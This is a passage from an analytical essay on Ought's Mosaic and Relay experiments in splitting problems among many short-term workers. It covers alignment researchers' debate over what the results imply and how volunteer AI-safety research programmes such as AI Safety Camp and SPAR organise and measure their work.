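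Even so, it explains why a single overhead multiplier is a poor summary of Relay. With ten-minute turns and growing notes, a 15-minute task takes five turns, a multiplier of 3.3, while a 19-minute task has no multiplier because nobody ever finishes it. The same rule could therefore account for both the puzzles that Relay's players solved with modest overhead and the ones on which they stalled.

### Wentworth's reading of Relay

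In 2022 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that Relay had turned out as one should expect from looking at companies. He wrote that anyone who has done skilled work at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans split problems badly. He gave the example of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and drafts it with a lawyer who knows the law. He expected that an owner who also knew the law would write a much better contract. Wentworth presented his argument as a deliberately one-sided rant and said that his considered opinions were usually kinder.

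His account of the experiment has some mistakes. He thought turns lasted about five minutes, though he was unsure, but they lasted ten. With the reading and writing times in the model above, a five-minute turn would leave no useful time. He also recalled hearing from Christiano about a forthcoming Ought experiment in the summer of 2019 and expecting it to fail. Relay had ended the previous November, so he may have been thinking of Ought's later experiments.

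The most damaging part of Wentworth's account came from a participant, who told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people constantly repeated work. Eventually, the participant said, one person, supposedly the same one most of the time, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth thought this story basically matched the official write-up.

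The participant's story partly matches what Goldhaber and Evans reported. They described messy notes, a bug that nobody found, and a few people who did much of the work. But they also described three players who solved Prize Strings by building on each other's work, and they mentioned no puzzle that one person solved alone. Another player wrote that he made the most progress when the notes gave him a clear next step. The participant's story may be true of some chains, but players solved only four puzzles in all, so it can have happened at most four times, and probably fewer.

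Wentworth's broader claim doesn't depend on these details. He accepted that some problems divide well, and cited assembly lines as proof. But he argued that alignment depends on whether people can split every part of the problem without missing anything crucial. Relay can't settle this, because players may have missed a good split for any of the 36 puzzles they didn't solve.

Companies are uncertain evidence too, because employees stay for months or years and can talk to each other. One commenter objected that groups obviously achieve things that individuals cannot. Wentworth replied that a hundred people also put in a hundred times as many hours as one person. He said the relevant test is whether a group can do such things without any one member doing a large part of the work.

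Another commenter roughly guessed, from a handful of projects, mostly in programming, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. A hundred people would then work ten times as fast as one, an overhead multiplier of ten. For seven people the multiplier would be about 2.6, twice what Aghayi and LaToza measured in their crowds of seven. Many projects could tolerate either figure, so the experience of ordinary teams only weakly supports the view that dividing hard problems is hopeless.

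### Strangers and practised copies

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that he had predicted Relay's poor result. Before anyone had played, he wrote that ten-minute turns seemed close to impossible for the cubes puzzle in Buck Shlegeris's original proposal, because explaining things is so hard. He expected a slowdown of more than 50-fold, so a puzzle that took one person five hours would take a relay over 250 person-hours, or more than 1,500 players. A 45-minute puzzle seemed much more feasible to him, since explaining how to solve it would probably take less than ten minutes.

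The results fit his view of the shorter puzzles fairly well. Ought estimated that the four puzzles players solved would have taken one person between 24 and 60 minutes. The 50-fold figure remains untested. All of Relay's players together worked for about 47 hours, less than a fifth of the time he thought the cubes puzzle would need. That was far too little time to distinguish a 50-fold slowdown from a puzzle that no relay could solve.

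Shah had also thought it plausible that the fifth player on a shorter puzzle would ignore all the earlier notes and work out the answer, leaving others to write the code. This is close to the story Wentworth later heard. Looking back, Shah said he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, though he couldn't find a record of saying so at the time. His view is consistent with the turn-length model, but Ought never tried turns of that length.

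Shah also recalled, with some doubt, that Ought had focused on the hardest cases to find where the method fails. That describes the challenge problems Ought planned in spring 2018 better than the experiments it ran that autumn, when it was still aiming for "simple" problems. The poor results are therefore somewhat more worrying than his recollection suggests.

Shah's main reply to Wentworth was that AI workers would differ from Relay's players. If every worker is a copy of the same model, developers can design a careful protocol once and use it for all of them, whereas in a human organisation every new person has to learn it. Shah thought Relay's players could have done significantly better with a protocol agreed in advance, though he was not highly confident. Wentworth accepted the point about copies, but added that if so much depended on the protocol, proposals should make it central and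 testing it on humans should be a high priority.

The flash teams offer some support for Shah's view, since teams with a plan needed little more than half as many hours as teams without one. But identical workers can still lose context, as the copies in Liu's relays did. Those copies had not practised a protocol together, so Liu's result is evidence against relying on copies alone, but it doesn't show how much practice would help.

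In 2019, Ought itself trained GPT-2, an early language model, to split up questions such as where the river that starts at Shannon Pot ends. The system looked up the parts on Google, combined the results, and answered about 30% of a standard set of such questions. The wording of a question like this already suggests the steps, which are to find the river and then find where it ends. For estimates, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, the model's steps matched people's only 15% of the time. Ought took these results as weak initial evidence that training models to split tasks might be promising.

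Vaniver saw a problem with learning to split tasks through practice. People can find out how many golf balls fit in a Boeing 737, but it is much harder to find out which way of thinking gives the best estimates. Two approaches may also work separately but fail when people mix them. Mosaic's unsettled rule about spare time is a small example, since either habit can work if everyone shares it.

Shah also expected size to help. After 100 rounds of training in which each agent may ask two sub-questions, the final model approximates a group of $2^{100}$ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also worried that a huge tree would favour persuasive messages over correct ones. For example, a worker far down might return an urgent warning for the person at the top, and everyone in between might pass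 it on in good faith. Ought's two-month tree had only 43 questions, including the main one, so its experiments provide no real evidence about such large groups.

### Shared goals and free labour

Wei Dai doubted that lessons from human institutions carry over to groups of AI copies. People have different interests, he pointed out, even if most of them are consciously trying to help, and their time is expensive. In the economic theories he had studied, most inefficiency comes from differing interests. If you assume that everyone wants the same thing, it becomes puzzling why large firms exist at all. He asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations. (Dai was not defending the scheme, about which he was "pretty skeptical" himself.)

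Wentworth thought organisations struggle to pass on information even when their members agree on what they want. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were not competing for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

Another commenter supported him with a story about a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The residents trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating what each person was allowed to do. Then they agreed that anyone could do what they wanted if they paid the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This massively reduced the negotiating, because they no longer had to meet to weigh how much an outing mattered to one person against the risk to the others.

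The experiments support Wentworth on this point. Relay's players had little reason to work against each other, though some may have preferred solving the puzzle themselves to preparing it for the next person. The copies in Liu's relays had no obvious conflict of interest either, and useful clues still disappeared from their notes. Groups can lose context even when their members' interests don't differ, though differing interests may make the loss worse.

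Dai's point about free labour is harder to answer. Needing ten times as much labour would make most human projects impractical, but it hardly matters if copies cost almost nothing. MAKER used about three model calls per move, and the extra calls made it reliable. But free labour doesn't help when reading time keeps growing along the chain. In the model with ten-minute turns, the limit is 18 useful minutes whether 20 people or 20 million take part. The disagreement depends partly on whether the time spent on each hand-over stays fixed or grows with the task, which Ought didn't measure.

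### Knowledge that has to overlap

A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams gave a more specific reason for doubt. Ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their understanding of the task overlaps heavily. At one job, the commenter had sketched algorithms, read specifications for lasers and chips, and worked out what users needed, without being the best at any of these. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was to change the algorithm, which someone who knew only about the laser would not have considered. The commenter expected such a project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

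Vaniver raised a similar objection to trees. A car designer may sketch each part separately, then change some of them after learning more about the others. If the engine turns out heavier than planned, for example, the car needs stronger brakes. In a tree, the person working on the engine can't tell the person working on the brakes. She has to report the change to someone above them both, who may not realise that it matters. If the information doesn't get through, people in both branches may do the same work twice. Shared notes would partly solve this, but Vaniver thought they would weaken a safeguard, because a worker who can write to them can affect more than the answer to her own question.

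Ought never varied how much its participants' knowledge overlapped, so its experiments can't test these arguments directly, and the closest evidence comes from other studies. The strangers in the online-shop crowds lost little time by not having overlapping knowledge, but the researchers had planned how the parts fitted together, and nothing forced them to change that plan during the session. METR's contractors were far slower than the maintainers, even though nobody had split up the work.

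These results are consistent with the commenter's experience if overlapping knowledge matters most while people are still deciding what the parts should be. They don't show how many people need that knowledge, or for how long. Vaniver shared the intuition that big thoughts need big contexts, but considered it an empirical question that experiments could help answer.

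## What this implies for volunteer research programmes

A volunteer research programme is an organised effort in which unpaid people, usually part-time, carry out parts of a research agenda. Someone planning one might read about Mosaic and Relay and reason as follows:

1. Volunteers have little time and little context.
2. Ought's participants had little time and little context.
3. When Ought's participants divided up problems, they usually failed or took much longer than one person would have.
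4. So volunteers who divide up research will usually fail too.

Volunteers in a research programme can have far more time than Relay players, who had ten minutes per turn. AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which small teams work on research projects, expects ten hours a week from everyone who joins. Over the 14 weeks of its 2026 projects, that comes to 140 hours per person, about three times the combined total for all 98 Relay players.

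Ought also withheld context on purpose, which a volunteer research programme has no reason to do. Volunteers can read the background papers, ask the person who set a task to clarify it, and return the next week to a problem they still remember. In the Polymath projects, for example, mathematicians worked on research problems together in public online discussions, with no limit on how long anyone could read or think.

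Divided work went badly at Ought, but the limits may not have been the main reason. Participants also had to plan how to divide the work themselves, and Aghayi and LaToza's crowds lost little time when researchers did that planning for them.

So the conclusion doesn't follow, but Ought's results could still apply to volunteers if some of the same problems arise when people have more time.

### What carries over

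A volunteer who works on a project only in the evenings has to remind herself each time where she left off. Suppose this takes 20 minutes. If she gives ten hours a week in five sessions of two hours, she loses an hour and 40 minutes, or a sixth of her time. If she does all ten hours on a Saturday, she loses only 20 minutes. (These numbers are invented.)

Some volunteers also quit halfway through, and the team has to take over their work, possibly without any notes. Relay players, by contrast, knew that their turns would end after ten minutes and could prepare for it.

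Research is also harder than Ought's tasks in two ways. An SAT question comes with the passage that answers it, whereas a research question may depend on dozens of papers, and part of the work is finding them. And Project Euler tells players immediately whether an answer is right, so the 41 players who worked on the step-number puzzle knew they hadn't solved it, even though they never found their bug. Without that check, a research team with a similar bug might publish the result.

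One team in the 2025 camp studied the errors of sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. According to AI Safety Camp (2025), the team got stuck while training another tool, and some of its other experiments were inconclusive. The team had no website where it could check whether its explanation of the errors was right.

Beginners also need time to learn the subject. One critic estimated that a 2023 team had spent 24 person-weeks on a post. A member of the team thought 12 to 15 was closer, and said they were beginners who had spent much of that time learning about the topic. The member, who had worked about ten hours a week, also found it difficult to do the work part-time.

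### How three programmes are organised

AI Safety Camp spends about as long preparing projects as carrying them out. For the 2026 edition, people who wanted to lead a project had to apply by 28 September 2025. The organisers commented on their plans and offered each of them at least one call, and the final versions were due three weeks later. The leads then had until 21 December to choose their teams, and work began on 12 January. The 15 weeks from the first deadline to the start of work were one week longer than the projects.

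In its proposal template, AI Safety Camp asks project leads for the first step, a backup plan, the least ambitious version of the project and what the team will have produced by the end. The organisers want to know whether a remote team could do the project in three months, and they suggest that leads with very ambitious plans pick a smaller goal. A normal team has three to five people, including the lead. If a lead asks someone else to schedule the meetings and that person doesn't, the lead has to step in.

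Mosaic's participants had to do all of this planning in 90-second pieces, and no one saw the whole problem. The camp's leads have research experience, understand the whole project and work on it for at least ten hours a week.

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which called itself a "part-time, volunteer research program" on its earlier website, relies on mentors. In spring 2026, it offered more than 130 projects, which ran from 16 February to 16 May. Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week and don't need research experience. Their mentors usually have about as much experience as someone late in a PhD. According to SPAR, mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week on supervision, and mentees must submit regular written reports.

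Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in autumn 2025, or almost four per project. Four mentees work a combined 20 to 80 hours a week. If mentors with more time supervise the busier teams, each hour of supervision covers about eight to ten hours of work.

Apart Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, runs much shorter events. It describes its sprints on Apart Research's *About* page as weekend research hackathons that are open to anyone. A sprint lets people test an idea, and promising projects can continue in a longer fellowship. (Buck Shlegeris, who had the idea for Relay, is on Apart's board.)

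| | AI Safety Camp | SPAR | Apart sprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 weeks | 13 weeks | A weekend |
| Hours per week | 10 | 5–20 | Not applicable |
| Total hours per person | 140 | 65–260 | At most a weekend |
| People per project | Usually 3–5 | About 4, plus a mentor | About 5 sign-ups per submitted project |
| Supervision | A lead working at least 10 hours a week, weekly meetings | A mentor for 2–10 hours a week, written reports | A coordinator runs the sprints |
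| Projects | 27 public projects in 2026 | 137 in spring 2026 | More than 1,700 in over 50 sprints |

People may work fewer hours than a programme expects. Charlie Steiner interviewed participants and mentors for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022) and put the work at about a hundred hours. Small unpaid teams in Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce work a similar amount, at eight hours a week for 12 weeks, or 96 hours per person.

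These programmes can also be selective. For its latest round, SPAR received 6,000 applications and expected to accept well over 500 mentees, according to Kairos (2026). That is about one place for every 12 applications, although one person may have sent several. Relay accepted almost anyone who signed up, so its players probably varied more in skill than SPAR's mentees do.

### What the volunteers produce

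All fourteen teams in the 2023 edition of AI Safety Camp presented their findings at its closing weekend. Some had published a paper or a post by the time the organisers summarised the results, and most were still working. The camp's completion rate was much higher than Relay's four solved puzzles out of 40, but its standard was also much lower, because teams could present unfinished work whereas Project Euler accepts only correct answers.

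The results of the 2025 projects varied widely. According to AI Safety Camp, a team of four found that punctuation plays a surprisingly large part in how some language models process text, and submitted a paper to a major AI conference. Another team of four took about a month and a half to prepare a workshop submission on detecting deception in language models. A team of 23, which studied how models predict series of numbers, reported only intermediate results. The largest team had less to show by the end than some of the small ones, but three projects on different topics are weak evidence of how team size affects results.

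In its appeal for the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp listed eleven projects that had later received a total of $1.4 million in grants. Almost two-thirds of this money went to two projects, one on policy for high-risk AI and one on whether advanced AI is inherently unsafe. Nine of the eleven came from the first eight editions, which had 74 teams according to an earlier appeal. So about one in eight of those teams later received a grant that the organisers knew of. A grant is evidence that a funder found the project promising, but not that the volunteers' research was right.

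SPAR says most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints, but Kairos reported just over 50 publications from more than 800 people. With four people per project, that would be about 200 projects, only about a quarter of which led to a publication. SPAR could still be right, because papers often appear long after a round has ended and Kairos's figure may leave out preprints.

Apart Research has had more than 8,700 participants and 1,700 submitted projects, or about five participants per project, so either teams were fairly large or many people joined a sprint without submitting anything. Apart also lists more than 60 publications. Even if all of them began at a sprint, which is unlikely because Apart has its own research staff, only about one submission in 28 led to a publication. A rate this low is to be expected if most sprints are a way to try out ideas.

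Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), which the camp's organisers commissioned, concluded that the camp contributes mainly by bringing new researchers into the field. It estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, which would be about 7 to 13 of the 130 participants in the 2024 edition. Kairos similarly identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after going through its programmes, though some of them would probably have done so anyway.

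In Relay, the time players spent reading counted as overhead because the aim was to solve the puzzle. But if a volunteer spends 40 of her 140 hours learning about a subject and later becomes a researcher, those may have been her most useful hours. A programme that produces research slowly can therefore still succeed at training people. For an organiser who mainly wants results, however, that success isn't evidence that volunteers are an efficient way to get them.

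### Whole questions instead of fragments

None of the three programmes gives strangers short tasks without context, as Ought did. Even at Apart's weekend sprints, people submit whole projects.

The projects SPAR listed for spring 2026 show how large the pieces of research are. Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio wanted to know whether checking orders for synthetic DNA would help prevent its misuse. Her mentees would study three to five similar efforts, such as controls on explosives, and use them to judge how likely such checks are to succeed. Mentees can do this without knowing the rest of Schmitt's research. They do need to know why they are comparing these efforts, but they have weeks to find out.

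Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered several projects on how countries could verify an international agreement on AI. They included monitoring the production of AI chips, assessing whether existing chips are secure enough to use for verification, and limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with anything outside the group. Different people can do these projects separately, and Scher knows how they fit together. He divided a larger question, but each mentee's part takes at least 65 hours, as long as 390 Relay turns.

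Larger teams in the 2025 edition of AI Safety Camp split up in a similar way. A team of six first worked together to study an existing system for automating research, then formed three sub-teams with different projects. In another team, members based in the United States worked mostly on their own projects and met weekly to discuss them. Members of both teams could learn about each other's work, so they kept some of the overlapping knowledge that participants in a strict tree of questions would lack.

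The absence of short tasks doesn't show that they would fail. Many volunteers join to learn how to do research, find a job or become a co-author, and a series of ten-minute tasks would not help much with any of these. Organisers may therefore avoid such tasks because few people would sign up, even if the tasks worked well.

### What 120 hours can buy

Suppose volunteers offer a project 120 hours in total, and each needs two hours to read the background before contributing. If 40 people give three hours each, each has one hour left for useful work, or 40 hours in total. If four people give 30 hours each, each has 28 hours left, or 112 in total, which is almost three times as much.

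In general, if $n$ people share $H$ hours equally and each needs $r$ hours to read in, the useful time is

$$H - nr,$$

as long as each person gives at least $r$ hours.

| People | Hours each | Useful hours if reading in takes 2 hours | Useful hours if it takes 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 118 | 110 |
| 4 | 30 | 112 | 80 |
| 12 | 10 | 96 | 0 |
| 40 | 3 | 40 | 0 |

Two hours is a plausible assumption. METR's skilled contractors took over an hour longer than the maintainers to make small fixes in code the contractors didn't know, and a research topic usually takes longer to learn.

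The formula leaves out coordination time. At ten hours a week, the four volunteers would finish in three weeks. If they meet for an hour each week, they lose another 12 person-hours and have 100 left. Forty people would probably need more coordination. If an organiser spends half an hour with each volunteer explaining the task and checking the result, that takes 20 hours for 40 people and two hours for four.

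One person working alone would lose the least working time, but the project would take her 12 weeks at the same pace. If she left halfway through, nobody else would know the work. Nobody would be checking it either, and she might lack a skill the project needs. A small team loses some hours but reduces these risks.

Forty people can be the better choice if reading in is very quick. If it takes five minutes, they lose only about three hours between them and have almost 117 left, close to what a team of four would have. They could also finish in an afternoon. Suitable tasks include labelling clear-cut examples and giving an independent opinion on a short text. But Ought's film-review judges had trouble agreeing even when they had only a few hundred characters to read, so a quick start doesn't guarantee a reliable result.

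### Designing a programme

The best-supported advice is to ask volunteers for much more time than they need for the reading they must do before starting. This follows from arithmetic, and the turn-length model gave the same result for a relay. If the reading takes two hours, someone who gives 20 hours spends a tenth of them on it. Organisers can find out how long the reading takes by timing the first few volunteers, which Ought didn't do.

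Lasting teams are useful for the same reason, since people who stay don't have to learn the background again. They may also get better at working together. Ought came to want persistent groups in both Mosaic and Relay, and SPAR's mentors and mentees often continue together after a project ends. But neither is a comparison with teams of strangers, so the evidence that lasting teams work together better is moderate at best. People who have worked together for months may also stop questioning each other's assumptions, so it's worth occasionally having an outsider look at the results.

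LaToza and colleagues' programming experiments provide good evidence for agreeing on the form of each result beforehand. For a literature review, that form could be a table with one row per study, fixed columns, and a standard mark for anything a study did not measure. Without that mark, the person who merges the tables can't tell whether an empty cell means that the study lacks the figure or that the volunteer didn't look for it.

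The evidence for splitting work into short tasks is weaker for research, because teams often discover partway through that they need a different kind of result. For example, a volunteer filling in a table of studies might find that half of them define success differently, which makes the column the team agreed on misleading. The project lead therefore has to be available to change the table, and the other volunteers need to hear about the change before they fill in more rows. Weekly meetings would help, although nobody has tested how often a team should meet.

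There is moderate support for testing work before handing it over, mainly from Relay's step-number bug. A volunteer handing over a data analysis could include ten invented survey responses and their average, worked out by hand. If the program returns a different number, the next person knows something is wrong before running it on the real data. Written arguments are harder to test. The next person could try to restate the main conclusion and the reasons for it from the notes alone, while the author is still around to correct her, but this is only a suggestion.

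The case for reserving some turns for tidying notes is weaker, because rewriting notes can lose clues, as it did in Liu's relays. It's safer for the person tidying to leave the original record alone and write a short guide to it, giving the current state of the work, the next step and links to the details. A newcomer can then start quickly without losing observations that may matter later.

Several judges can help when a decision is subjective, such as whether an interview answer expresses support for a policy. Each judge should write down a verdict and a reason before seeing the others' verdicts. The organisers should fix the number of judges and the voting rule in advance, since Ought's film-review results changed considerably depending on the rule. If the judges often disagree, the question may be unclear, and rewording it could be better than adding judges.

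Most of the evidence for having a paid coordinator comes from volunteer programmes themselves. AI Safety Camp's organisers spend more than half of their time on communication and logistics that help participants get to work. For its 2026 edition, the camp planned to pay two organisers a total of $61,000 to run 25 projects, or about $2,400 per project. If four people give a project 140 hours each, organiser pay comes to a little over $4 per donated hour.

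An earlier AI Safety Camp funding appeal described a cheaper version in which the organisers would start the programme but not support teams during their projects or evaluate the results. Nobody has compared how teams do under the two versions, and organisations that raise money for staff have an interest in presenting staff as necessary. But other organisations have also chosen to pay people. At the end of 2018, Ought decided to hire someone mainly to run experiments, and it later moved from volunteers to paid contractors. Kairos had only three staff in January 2026, but is now hiring research managers to support SPAR's less experienced mentors.

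Paying volunteers can also make them more reliable. AI Safety Camp described stipends as a "commitment device" that also lets young researchers give up side jobs. It proposed $1,000 per team member, or about $7 an hour for 140 hours, but had no money for stipends when it announced the 2026 edition. An organiser who can't afford both stipends and a coordinator is probably better off with a coordinator, because $61,000 would pay two people to support 25 projects but cover stipends for only 61 team members. This judgement is based on cost, since no experiment has compared the two.

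### Tasks that machines can do

The case for giving volunteers short, self-contained tasks has also weakened because AI agents can now do many of them. METR has found that agents can often complete software tasks that take skilled people hours. A task that anyone can do in ten minutes from a complete description, with a test for the result, is the easiest kind to give to an agent. An organiser who has managed to divide a project into such tasks may not need forty volunteers to do them, but she may still need a few people who know the project well enough to choose the tasks, notice when the results don't fit together, and change the plan.
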